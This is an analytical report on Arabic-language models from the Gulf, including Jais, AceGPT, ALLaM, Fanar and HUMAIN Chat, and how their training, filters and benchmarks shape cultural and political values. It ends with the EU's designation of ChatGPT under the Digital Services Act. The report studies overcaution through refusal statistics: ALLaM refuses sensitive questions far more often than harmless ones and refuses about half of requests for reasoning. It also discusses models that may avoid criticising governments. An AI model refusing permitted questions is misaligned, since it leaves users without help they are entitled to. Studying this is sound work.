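A model can be factually accurate and still show poor judgement about culture. It might recommend a wine to a family planning a Ramadan meal, or make a joke about the Prophet that most Muslims would find offensive. Developers in Abu Dhabi have good reason to train models to avoid such responses, and Californian companies make similar choices for their own users. Khaleej Times describes the safety rules in Jais 2 as designed around regional norms of communication instead of Western assumptions.

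That defence is weaker for elections, corruption and repression. Arabs disagree about these subjects as much as anyone does, and the benchmark used to test Jais reflects this by including an opposition perspective. When a developer lists repression alongside religious custom as a regional sensitivity, reluctance to discuss political prisoners can look like politeness, even though the discussion would mainly offend those responsible for imprisoning them.

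Religion is a harder case, because many believers want the limits that the law imposes. A chatbot can speak of Islam with respect and still explain what the religion's critics believe, or help a user who has lost their faith and is afraid to tell their parents. If it refuses, it protects the feelings of people outside the conversation but leaves the user without help.

The UAE's control over AI models has limits. Albergotti expects governments to find them harder to control than social media, partly because open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone and dissidents can retrain them. Abu Dhabi has made retraining easier by releasing Jais 3 under a licence that lets anyone modify it, so an Emirati exile could remove its political restrictions and keep its excellent Arabic.

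## Saudi Arabia and Qatar: ALLaM, AceGPT and Fanar

Saudi Arabia and Qatar also support Arabic models, but neither has an AI law that specifies what values a model must express, so developers have had to decide for themselves where local norms should come from. AceGPT, a project of Chinese and Saudi institutions, used an American model to judge which answers suited Arab culture. For ALLaM, Saudi Arabia's data authority had people check the preferred answers. Qatar's Fanar looks up Islamic texts before it answers many religious questions, and a separate filter checks its answers for cultural fit.

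### How AceGPT learned what suits Arab culture

The Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data launched AceGPT in September 2023 with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. In its publication *AceGPT*, the institute promised versions with up to 70 billion parameters by the end of 2024.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe training the first two versions, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, in *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic*. They wanted to fix a weakness of models that had learned to chat largely from translated English examples. They put 20 open questions to an early version of Jais, such as who the famous writers and poets in history were. Only 3 of the 25 people it named had Arabic names. Asked about holy books, it described only the Bible.

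The team trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic text, then fine-tuned it on examples that included about 43,000 Arabic questions from the website Quora, with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4. They had GPT-4 answer in Arabic because its replies depend partly on the language of the question. When they asked in English whether it is forbidden for a woman to confess her love to a man, GPT-4 said no, because social norms had changed. In Arabic, it said that Islam does not necessarily forbid this, but that she should be modest and could tell him directly or through her family.

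The last stage was reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses one model's judgments to train another.

AceGPT writes two answers, and GPT-4 picks the better one without giving reasons. GPT-4's instructions ask for a relevant, accurate, helpful and detailed answer, and add that it "should follow Arabic culture, customs, beliefs, and laws". If one answer resembled GPT-4's own English reply and the other its Arabic reply, GPT-4 would probably choose the one like its Arabic reply.

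The team uses many such verdicts to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score, r. For this pair, training tries to reduce the loss

−ln σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the reward model scores B one point above A, the loss is 0.31. If it scores A one point above B, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes B's score up and A's down more strongly.

AceGPT then answers about 30,000 further questions from Quora, and the reward model scores its answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation makes the words in high-scoring answers more likely. It works in small steps, because changing a word's probability by more than 20 percent in one update brings no further gain. For example, if "family" had a 10 percent chance of being the next word, and answers that used it scored better than expected, there would be no gain from raising that chance above 12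 percent in that update. After many updates, AceGPT could learn to bring up modesty and family in answers about love without anyone having written a rule for it.

### What follows from an American judge

GPT-4's judgments about Arab culture come from the text OpenAI trained it on and the answers OpenAI's raters preferred. AceGPT therefore learned an American company's model's standard of what suits Arabs. Because GPT-4 associates Arabic with Islam, a Lebanese Christian or a secular Tunisian who asked AceGPT about confessing love might receive unwanted religious guidance.

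The judge also has no single set of "Arabic laws" to follow. Lebanon permits alcohol, for example, while Kuwait bans it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat Arabs as one community and overlook differences between groups. Liang, Orel and colleagues address this problem in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) with a preference dataset that accounts for the user's country. Most of that team works at MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that helps build Jais.

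GPT-4 was also biased towards the first answer, choosing it about 80 percent of the time. The AceGPT team therefore showed it each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs for which it chose the same answer both times, about 12,000 of 40,000. A judge that ignored the content and randomly picked the first answer 80 percent of the time would choose the same answer both times for 32 percent of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 12,800. The number of surviving pairs is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 based its choices on the answers' content.

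More reassuringly, GPT-4's verdicts on 800 examples had a correlation of 0.84 with human judgements. But the instructions mention accuracy, helpfulness and detail as well as culture, so people and GPT-4 may have agreed mainly on which answer was better written. The team also added 12,000 English comparisons from public datasets, partly to stop AceGPT from exploiting GPT-4's quirks. As a result, half of the reward model's training pairs came from datasets unrelated to Arab culture.

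For users, one advantage of an American judge is that it has little reason to protect a Gulf government. A panel chosen by a ministry might know local customs much better but still reject an accurate answer about political prisoners.

### AceGPT's own cultural test

Huang and colleagues measured the result with a benchmark called Arabic Cultural and Value Alignment (ACVA). They had GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, generate more than 8,000 true and false statements on topics such as Arab countries, weddings and Islamic law. Arabic speakers reviewed a sample of the topics, which produced a checked set of 2,486 statements. The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both false alarms and misses. A perfect score is 100 percent.

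| Model | All statements | Checked statements |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B chat | 61.4% | 66.8% |
| AceGPT 7B before AI feedback | 42.5% | – |
| AceGPT 7B | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| AceGPT 13B before AI feedback | 74.2% | – |
| AceGPT 13B | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 79.0% |

Training with AI feedback raised the smaller model's score by 27 points, which the team takes as evidence of better alignment with Arab culture and values. But random guessing would score roughly 50 percent. The smaller model probably favoured one answer or failed to reply in the required form, and the training may have corrected that problem more than it improved the model's grasp of culture. The larger model did not have this problem and gained less than one point.

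The test also measures less than its name suggests. One published example is the statement that the agal, the cord that holds an Arab man's headscarf in place, is a kind of shoe. Another is that Arabs founded algebra. A model can judge both correctly without sharing or respecting anyone's values.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. The test labels as true a statement that Arabs bury their dead facing east, towards Mecca and Medina, but Mecca is west of Dubai. GPT-3.5 scored only 75.6 percent on the statements it had generated.

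AI feedback also made the larger model more useful in general. Human evaluators rated its answers at least as good as those of GPT-3.5 57 percent of the time before this stage and 73 percent afterwards. The team had not tested AceGPT for misinformation or bias, so it limited the model to academic research.

### ALLaM's human-checked answers

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government body, built ALLaM to support "the cultural values of the Arabic-speaking world". Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) warn in *ALLaM* that models trained mainly on English could cause "slow and irreversible manipulation of regional identities", an argument similar to one Putin has made for Russian models. But three of the four models in the ALLaM paper began as Llama 2, and half of the Arabic text used to train them further had been machine-translated from English.

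*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped to compile ALLaM's dataset. Ministries are likely to write favourably about their own policies, and the experiments with Chinese state media showed that training on such material can shift a model's political answers.

For fine-tuning, the developers consulted subject experts and local institutes that specialise in areas such as the Arabic language, history and politics. The resulting model gave terse answers and had few safeguards, so the developers added preference training. Early testers supplied some of the prompts, and the developers chose others on subjects including ethical dilemmas, Middle Eastern culture, religion, illegal activities and human rights.

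AceGPT had relied on AI judgments of answers at scale, which ALLaM's developers deliberately avoided. A tester identified a good answer to each prompt, or a model wrote one and a person checked it. The rejected answers came from ALLaM or a similar model, and nobody checked that they were worse. The developers collected 25,854 comparisons this way. They then had the model answer each prompt ten more times and used those answers as further rejected examples, which produced about 245,000 comparisons after filtering.

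ALLaM's developers trained it with direct preference optimisation, which makes the approved answer more likely relative to the rejected ones without needing a separate reward model.

This gives each reviewer a lot of influence. Suppose a tester asks whether a person should go to prison for criticising the government on social media. If the reviewer approves an answer that stresses public order, up to ten other answers, which may defend free speech, become examples of what ALLaM should not say. Approving a defence of free speech would push the model equally hard in the other direction.

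ALLaM's answers to such questions therefore depend on what the reviewers considered "aligned". Bari and colleagues name the subjects in their preference data but don't explain in that account what standard the reviewers applied. The Jais team published some of its rules for political answers, so outsiders can at least criticise them.

The developers also had people compare ALLaM with other chatbots on seven subjects, including politics, with ten two-part questions on each. A good answer had to be coherent, grammatical and reasonable, and free of toxicity, hate speech and bias. ALLaM's 13-billion-parameter model ranked second to GPT-4 overall. But ten political questions are very few, and the instructions don't define bias, so one evaluator might see it in criticism of the king and another in praise of him.

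With five examples in the prompt, the largest ALLaM model scored 79.0 percent on ACVA, and Meta's Llama 3 of the same size scored 80.3 percent. These results do not show that a Saudi developer is needed to teach a model Arab culture.

### From SDAIA to HUMAIN Chat

In May 2025 Saudi Arabia launched HUMAIN, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's de facto ruler, chairs the company. HUMAIN took over ALLaM from SDAIA and in August 2025 released HUMAIN Chat, an app that used a newer ALLaM model with 34 billion parameters. It promoted the app as a chatbot that understands Islamic and Middle Eastern culture as well as Arabic.

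The move separated the developer from SDAIA, which still writes the country's AI guidance, but both belong to the state. HUMAIN also has a commercial reason to make its chatbot useful, because one that refused every difficult question would lose users to ChatGPT.

HUMAIN has a conflict of interest when its chatbot answers questions about the crown prince, who chairs the company. Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018. In 2021 American intelligence agencies published their assessment that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill him. The Saudi government rejects this assessment. A balanced answer would report both positions, so HUMAIN's staff would have to train or allow the chatbot to repeat the accusation against their chairman. The preference data for the 2024 models included prompts on human rights, but that does not show how HUMAIN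 Chat answers questions about the killing.

HUMAIN Chat is no longer the only way to use ALLaM. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in August 2026 that the company wanted all developers to have access to its models, including ALLaM (Arab News, *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships*, 2026). The same month, HUMAIN began a partnership with Microsoft to offer ALLaM through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported. A business that builds an application this way is still subject to any restrictions in ALLaM's weights, but it can write its own system prompt.

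In September 2026, HUMAIN also announced humain-m3, an advanced Arabic model that the Chinese company MiniMax had developed for it, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the deal as part of a wider effort to deepen AI ties with China while pursuing large partnerships with American companies.

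This is in tension with the ALLaM team's warning about foreign influence on regional identity. MiniMax may have brought some Chinese restrictions with it, since Chinese models often refuse political requests about China. A customer can ask for different behaviour, but it must first explain what it wants. If HUMAIN gave MiniMax written instructions on religion and politics, they would be the closest thing to a Saudi values requirement for a model, though they would be part of a private contract rather than a law.

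### Fanar and its cultural filter

The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, develops Fanar. *Fanar* (2025) records that Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology sponsored the first version.

In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write that QCRI designed, built and runs every component of Fanar itself, and that this control makes it possible to align Fanar with "national values". But its main language model, Fanar-27B, began as Google's Gemma 3, which QCRI trained on another 120 billion tokens. Although QCRI can change the model and keep it running without Google's permission, the model started with whatever Gemma had learned about politics and morals.

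QCRI adjusts the model through fine-tuning and through preference training that draws on records of how people use Fanar. It also runs FanarGuard, a smaller model that checks users' prompts and Fanar's answers. QCRI trained FanarGuard on 468,000 prompts and responses in Arabic and English, labelled for harmlessness and cultural alignment. For example, advice on how to move in with a boyfriend may be harmless but could still score badly for cultural alignment.

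QCRI can adjust FanarGuard without retraining Fanar-27B, so a ministry that disliked an answer could ask for a fairly quick change.

### Looking up religious sources

Answering religious questions takes more than general cultural knowledge. A model that invents a verse of the Quran or misquotes a saying of the Prophet can mislead a believer about something very important to them. Fanar's developers reduce this risk with retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and the model then writes its answer from the passages found.

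The first version of Fanar used one retrieval process for all religious questions. The new version, which *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes, first classifies the question and then chooses a suitable tool.

| Example question | What Fanar-Sadiq does |
|---|---|
| May I work for a bank that charges interest? | Finds relevant passages and writes an answer that refers to them |
| What does the Quran's opening chapter say? | Retrieves the exact text, so that the model does not have to recall it |
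| How much of my savings must I give as zakat, the yearly alms? | Calculates the amount by fixed rules and checks the result |

Fanar then checks the answer before the user sees it. According to Abbas and colleagues, it marks quotations from the Quran so that software can verify them. *Fanar-Sadiq* reports that this combination of routing, tools and checks can make answers more reliable on public tests of Islamic knowledge.

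Retrieval also lets users look up the passages behind an answer, which is an advantage over AceGPT's method because nobody can look up why a reward model scored one answer above another.

The answers still depend on which texts are in the collection. QCRI runs both the data work and the model, so it ultimately chooses those texts, whatever advice it takes from religious scholars. Citations show users which sources Fanar used, but not which others it could have used.

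### When the schools of law disagree

Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, and Shia Islam has its own. The schools agree on much but differ on many practical questions. *Fanar-Sadiq* leaves wider coverage of the schools to future work, so the system may not always show users the full range of opinion.

Suppose a woman owns 100 grams of gold jewellery that she regularly wears, and asks how much zakat she owes on it. The Hanafi school generally requires her to pay 2.5 percent, which is 2.5 grams of gold. The other three Sunni schools generally exempt jewellery for personal use, so she would owe nothing. Someone must decide which school's rule to apply before a calculator can work out what she owes.

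Fanar could ask the woman which school she follows, or give both answers and explain the difference. Either would be better than presenting one school's view as the rule for all Muslims. But a short answer from a single school is easier to use, and many people who ask a chatbot for a number want only one.

Religious disagreements can also be political. In March 2011, during the Arab Spring, Saudi Arabia's Council of Senior Scholars declared that demonstrations were contrary to Islam. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, a prominent Egyptian scholar who lived in Qatar, publicly supported the uprisings in Egypt and Libya. If a user asks whether Islam allows protests against a ruler, a system that draws on a collection containing only one of these views will give a political answer backed by religious authority. Every quotation could be accurate, so neither a calculator nor a check for misquoted verses would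 detect the problem.

### What Saudi and Qatari principles say about values

Saudi Arabia has no law specifically about AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. A draft "AI Hub Law" from April 2025, which the government has not enacted, would let foreign organisations store data in "data embassies" in Saudi Arabia under their own country's law. SDAIA's guideline on generative AI is not binding.

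SDAIA published its AI Ethics Principles in September 2023. They describe AI ethics as the values and methods that guide "moral conduct", according to Latham & Watkins' *Lexology In Depth Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia*. The principles cover anyone who develops or uses AI in the country and name SDAIA as the enforcement authority, according to Morrison Foerster's *Saudi Arabia*. But some requirements concern "adopting entities", which suggests that organisations can choose whether to adopt the principles. Saudi Arabia has no AI law to back the principles, so they work mainly as guidance.

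The clearest statement on values is in SDAIA's National Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework of April 2026. According to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, the framework derives its general principles from Islamic values, including justice, transparency, human dignity and doing no harm. One of its seven ethical principles is that AI should respect human rights and "cultural values". Few people anywhere would object to this list, which does not specify how a chatbot should answer questions about apostasy, homosexuality or the monarchy.

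The framework sets out how organisations should identify risks, rate them and decide what to do about them. They rate likelihood and impact on a four-level scale and multiply the two, which gives a score from 1 to 16. If a company decides that its chatbot is likely to insult religion (3) and that the impact would be high (3), the score is 9, which counts as a high risk. But the company chooses both ratings and how much risk to tolerate, and the framework sets no tests for models. It resembles a process duty but is not legally binding. Gowling WLG calls it a flexible guide but expects it to influence future decisions on enforcement and liability.

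Qatar takes a similar approach. Its communications ministry (MCIT) has published separate ethical guidelines for developing and deploying AI and for using it. Qatar News Agency's *MCIT outlines efforts to establish regulatory ethical frameworks for AI use* reports that the ministry wants to advance a global dialogue on aligning innovation with "core human values", particularly privacy, fairness and transparency. The development guidelines cover these three values and call for human oversight, security and risk management. They are not currently binding, according to the law firm Al Ansari Associate, but they indicate what regulators expect. MCIT's *Policies and Reports* also lists a national AI policy as "upcoming".

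Both countries have binding laws on what people publish. Saudi Arabia's 2007 Anti-Cyber Crime Law allows up to five years in prison for producing or transmitting material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. Qatar's 2014 cybercrime law bans online content that violates "social values or principles". Neither law was written for chatbots, but a company that operates one in Riyadh or Doha has more to fear from these laws than from the AI principles, so it has much the same reason for caution as a company in the UAE.

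## What tests show about the values of Arabic models

Gulf developers promise models that respect local values, but published tests show little evidence that their models reflect those values more than global models do. The best global models do better than Gulf models on tests of knowledge about Arab culture. On sensitive subjects, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave answers closer to the views of Arab survey respondents than any Gulf-built model in the same study did. Hardly anyone has tested how the Gulf models answer political questions. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, found only a limited number of serious efforts to test cultural alignment.

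### Knowledge of Arab culture

Most cultural tests cover facts, customs and expressions. For example, in *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*, Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues (2025) asked models what it means to tell someone "your hand is in cold water". Their own model, Falcon Arabic, correctly answered that the person has a comfortable life. Alibaba's Qwen answered that it meant confusion and unrest, and Meta's Llama answered that the person needed help.

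*Jais 3* reports two larger tests in Arabic. AraDiCE-Culture has 180 questions, 30 from each of six Arab countries, and ArabCulture covers everyday common sense in 13 countries.

| Model | AraDiCE-Culture | ArabCulture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% | 93.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Jais 3 375B | 87.7% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.5% | 89.8% |
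| ALLaM 7B | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 75.4% | 79.7% |
| Fanar 2 27B | 55.9% | 34.2% |

Google's Gemma 4 did slightly better than the largest Jais 3 model, which has more than ten times as many parameters, although the difference on AraDiCE-Culture is only about three questions. Fanar 2's score on ArabCulture matches random guessing among three options. Its smaller predecessor scored 77.3 percent, so the low score probably has a technical cause. Regional training seems to help most in small models. The 3.7-billion-parameter Jais 3 scored 76.5 percent on AraDiCE-Culture, compared with 61.5 percent for the best rival of similar size.

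Questions about customs do not always have one right answer. When the Jais team had three AI judges check its Arabic benchmarks, it found an ArabCulture question with three equally plausible options, only one of which counted as correct. The team removed 5.3 percent of all questions for various faults.

Scores also vary by country. MBZUAI's *Measuring cultural commonsense in the Arabic-speaking world with a new benchmark* reports that in earlier tests on ArabCulture, models answered about 90 percent of the questions from Jordan correctly but did worse on those from Lebanon and Tunisia. They did best when the instructions were in English.

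### How a survey comparison works

Researchers can test values more directly by giving a model questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with people's. Suppose a survey asks whether a wife should get her husband's permission before she travels, and researchers ask two models the same question 100 times each. All the numbers here are invented.

| Answer | People | Model A | Model B |
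|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strongly agree | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 2. Agree | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 3. Disagree | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 4. Strongly disagree | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Average answer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Researchers can compare the averages by scoring a model as 1 minus its gap divided by 3, the largest possible gap on this scale. Model A scores a perfect 1, and Model B scores 1 − 0.2/3, or 0.93.

They can also compare the whole distribution by adding up the differences for the four options and halving the total. For Model A this distance is (50 + 80 + 10 + 20)/2, or 80 percent, so 80 of its 100 answers would have to change to match the people's. For Model B it is (10 + 0 + 10 + 0)/2, or 10 percent.

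Model A has the better average even though it never gives the most popular answer and never disagrees. Model B represents the country much better, including the minority who strongly disagree. A study that reports only averages can therefore give a better score to a model with bland answers that few people would give.

### Agreement with Arab respondents

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison that includes Gulf models, published as *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They tested 26 models, including small versions of ALLaM, Fanar and Jais 2, on 864 questions. The questions came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and the Arab Opinion Index, which the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies (ACRPS) in Doha runs in 14 Arab countries. One member of the team works at the Qatari institute that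 develops Fanar.

The team covered those 14 countries plus Iran and Turkey, and asked each question in English and in the local language. It also put each question in three ways, asking the model directly, telling it to imagine being, say, Kuwaiti, or asking how an average Kuwaiti would respond.

Their main score compares a model's answer with a country's average, like the first method above. They paid special attention to 29 questions on subjects that Western companies often train models to handle cautiously, such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. When models answered these, they scored 0.69 on average. That is only slightly above the score of about 0.67 that a model would get by choosing at random among four options, if people's average answer was near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 scored highest of the 26 models, but it is far more capable than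 the small Gulf models, so this does not show that regional training has no effect on values.

When asked in the local language, nearly every model moved further from the survey answers, including the Arabic-specialised ones, and the average loss was 0.05. The models also gave identical answers for all 14 Arab countries on 66.5 percent of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5 percent in English. ALLaM did this on only 22.6 percent of questions, the clearest advantage Zahraei and colleagues found for a Gulf model, although answers that differ by country can still be wrong.

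Research on India had a similar result. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites a study that compared Indian and global models with nationally representative surveys and found that the Indian models were no closer to local norms than the global ones. Regional fine-tuning did not solve the problem and sometimes damaged models' existing knowledge of the culture.

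### Whose values count as local

The data that Zahraei and colleagues used from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index do not cover the United Arab Emirates, so their study cannot show whether Jais or Falcon matches the views of Emiratis, whose norms the developers are most likely to have in mind. Their World Values Survey data include no Gulf monarchies, so the comparisons for Saudi Arabia and Qatar depend on the Arab Opinion Index. *NileChat* (2025) also compares models, including ALLaM and Jais, with the World Values Survey, but only for Egypt and Morocco.

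Results from one Arab country are a poor guide to results from another. In the Arab Opinion Index, countries differed most on social and cultural identity, with Lebanon at one end of the main dimension and Saudi Arabia and Qatar at the other. In *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, Keleg (2025) criticises developers and testers for assuming, without evidence, that Arabs share a single culture. The models' accuracy on the 29 sensitive questions also ranged from 0.53 for Algeria to 0.73 for Palestine.

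Even a perfect match with Saudi respondents would not show that a model follows Saudi official norms or gives lawful answers. Citizens may accept things that their government bans, or want stricter rules than the law contains. Some may also hide their opinions of the authorities from an interviewer. A model that repeated the government's position on everything could therefore get a low score.

In an earlier round of their project, Zahraei and colleagues asked seven models whether citizens must support the government's decisions even if they disagree with them. ALLaM strongly disagreed in English, disagreed in Arabic and agreed in Turkish. One question proves little about ALLaM's politics, but a model trained simply to demand obedience would probably not give these answers.

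### From multiple choice to conversation

A model may behave very differently when people ask it for advice or an explanation, as they usually do, than when a survey asks it to rate its agreement from 1 to 4. In the same seven-model round, ALLaM almost never refused when the team asked a plain survey question that needed only a number. When the team also asked for its reasoning, ALLaM refused 54 percent of the time in English and 49 percent in the local languages.

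The language of a question can affect a model's answer as much as the question's form. When the team asked GPT-4 in English how important God was in its life, it declined to answer because it was an AI. When asked in Arabic, it gave the maximum score of 10 and called God the centre of its life. An Arabic speaker may therefore get the answer a religious believer would give from an American model that nobody in the Gulf has trained.

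Liang and colleagues' test is closer to normal use because models write free-form answers, which another AI model judges for cultural fit. Relying on an AI judge is a weakness, as it was in AceGPT's training. The only Gulf-built model among their baselines is an older, 7-billion-parameter version of Jais, so newer Gulf models still need this kind of test.

A model can also describe a norm accurately without recommending it. It might explain Saudi Arabia's rules on male guardianship and then advise a woman on how to avoid them. A knowledge test would measure only the explanation.

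In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) compared a model's default answers with those it gave when asked to answer as an American or as a Saudi. They gave 24 questions about values to JEV, a model trained mainly on English that assigns a probability to each option and writes no text. When no nationality was specified, JEV's answers were closer to its American answers than to its Saudi ones in 15 of 16 combinations of language and request format.

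When Asseri and Asseri told JEV to answer as a Saudi instead of an American, its answers moved in roughly the right direction. In English, they covered 87 percent of the published difference between the two countries, and in Arabic, 62 percent. But JEV portrayed Saudis as less concerned with the long term than Americans, while published scores show them as slightly more concerned. A model can therefore imitate Saudi values fairly well on request, with some serious errors, and still answer more like an American by default.

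### Refusals on religion and sexuality

Zahraei and colleagues also give the best available figures on refusals by Gulf models. Models with full chatbot training refused to answer the 29 sensitive questions 23.9 percent of the time and harmless ones, such as how important family is, 12.4 percent of the time. The gap between the two rates was largest for ALLaM, at 37.6 percentage points, and almost zero for GPT-5.

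ALLaM's refusals do not necessarily mean that it protects Saudi norms. A developer might teach a model to avoid homosexuality because the subject offends conservative Saudis, or might copy an American company's caution about offending gay people, and the replies would look the same. The exact refusal figure is also uncertain, because the AI model that counted refusals sometimes included long, hedged replies that contained an answer.

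A model that refuses to answer may still have the relevant knowledge. The team looked at the probabilities that models gave to the possible answers when they refused. Those probabilities matched the survey slightly better than the answers the models gave freely, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.69.

### The missing political test

None of the 29 questions requires a model to criticise a king, explain why a dissident is in prison or help someone write a protest leaflet. Noels and colleagues included no Gulf models in their study of political refusals. A model can pass the Jais team's regional safety test by refusing, so passing it does not show that the model would answer political requests like these.

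*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* tested the model through HUMAIN Chat and reported high performance in areas such as reasoning, dialect and safety, but politics is not among the areas it lists. *FanarGuard* (2025) sets out the sensitive topics for Qatar's cultural filter, including apostasy, blasphemy laws, secularism and polygamy. The topics would make a good test of a model's religious values, but none concerns a ruling family, elections or political prisoners.

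ACRPS's *Araware* is more promising. It tests whether a model agrees more with one side's statements than the other's, for example on Palestine and Israel, and checks articles the model writes for political bias. It also places answers on scales such as traditional to secular. ACRPS has described these tests but has given no results for any model. A test about Israel would also show little about whether a Saudi model will criticise Saudi Arabia.

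For now, the public mostly has suspicions about the values of Arabic models. Gizmodo's *Saudi AI firm launches halal chatbot* repeats Bloomberg's concern that HUMAIN Chat may comply with Saudi censorship requests, which is plausible but untested.

A study of ten commercial models from large technology companies offers a good template for testing Arabic models. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, researchers made seven kinds of request, including for critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. The models were much more willing to criticise the authorities in countries such as Chile and Japan than in countries that punish such criticism, including Saudi Arabia.

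Testers could send ALLaM, Jais, Falcon and Fanar the same requests, in Arabic and English, about their home governments, neighbouring monarchies and distant democracies. They would also need to test global models for comparison. For example, if ALLaM refused 60 percent of requests to criticise the Saudi government and 10 percent of requests to criticise Chile's, its gap would be 50 points. If a global model refused 45 and 10 percent, its gap would be 35 points, so only 15 points of ALLaM's gap would be specific to ALLaM.

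The testers should also record what a model says when it answers. Readers from the country, including some who live in exile, could judge whether an answer reports the main accusation, gives only the government's reply or changes the subject. Running the requests through both the public app and the downloadable model would help to separate the effects of filters from those of training. For Fanar, testers could put the same questions to Google's Gemma 3, the model it started from, to see which political answers changed after developers in Qatar adapted it.

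## The Digital Services Act and the designation of ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 imposes the European Union's process duty on the largest online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, applied this duty to a chatbot for the first time by designating ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Lawyers disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The law is much clearer about factual errors than about political slant.

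### From designation to fines

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains that search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months. The Commission uses these numbers to decide whether to designate a service. The strictest rules take effect four months after the Commission notifies the provider that its service has been designated.

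The provider must then assess its systemic risks, which in the DSA are society-wide risks from a very large service's design, functioning or use. Article 34 of the DSA lists four groups of these risks. It requires an assessment at least once a year, and before the provider launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

| Risks in Article 34 | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | It writes a post that incites violence against a minority |
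| Fundamental rights, including free expression and media pluralism | Its answers on current affairs nearly all come from one newspaper group |
| Civic discourse, elections and public security | It tells voters to bring the wrong identity document |
| Public health, minors, well-being and gender-based violence | It encourages a teenager to stop eating |

The second group includes "the freedom and pluralism of the media". The third covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The law does not define a negative effect on civic discourse, so each provider must decide what counts as one on its own service. Providers must also consider deliberate manipulation and differences between regions and languages, so an assessment of ChatGPT's answers in English alone would be inadequate.

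The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects assessment to be harder for AI services because their models and features change quickly. A new model can alter thousands of political answers without adding any visible feature, and it is unclear whether such an update would require a new assessment.

Article 35 requires a provider to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. The article lists eleven kinds of measures, such as redesigning the service or testing its algorithms, and leaves the choice to the provider. The provider must pay particular attention to how its measures affect fundamental rights, so it has to consider freedom of expression both when it looks for risks and when it decides what to do about them.

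The provider must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance at least once a year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is either of the last two, the provider has one month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.

Outside researchers can also check the provider's work. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways to obtain data under Article 40. Researchers who pass a vetting procedure can request non-public data, and others who meet certain criteria can apply for publicly accessible data. The second way will probably yield less for a chatbot than for a social network, because most people's conversations with ChatGPT are private.

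The provider must publish its risk assessment, the measures it took to reduce risks and the audit report within three months of receiving that report, though it may remove confidential information. If it breaks these rules, the Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The offence would be failing to assess or reduce a risk properly, which a single bad answer would not normally prove. Investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), so a fine could come long after the election concerned.

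### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The lawmakers had services like Google in mind, but the definition does not require a list of links.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that language models could fall under the DSA but that the Commission had to decide "case-by-case", according to GDN Online. By April 2026 the figure had risen to about 159 million, and the Commission was still considering the question (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

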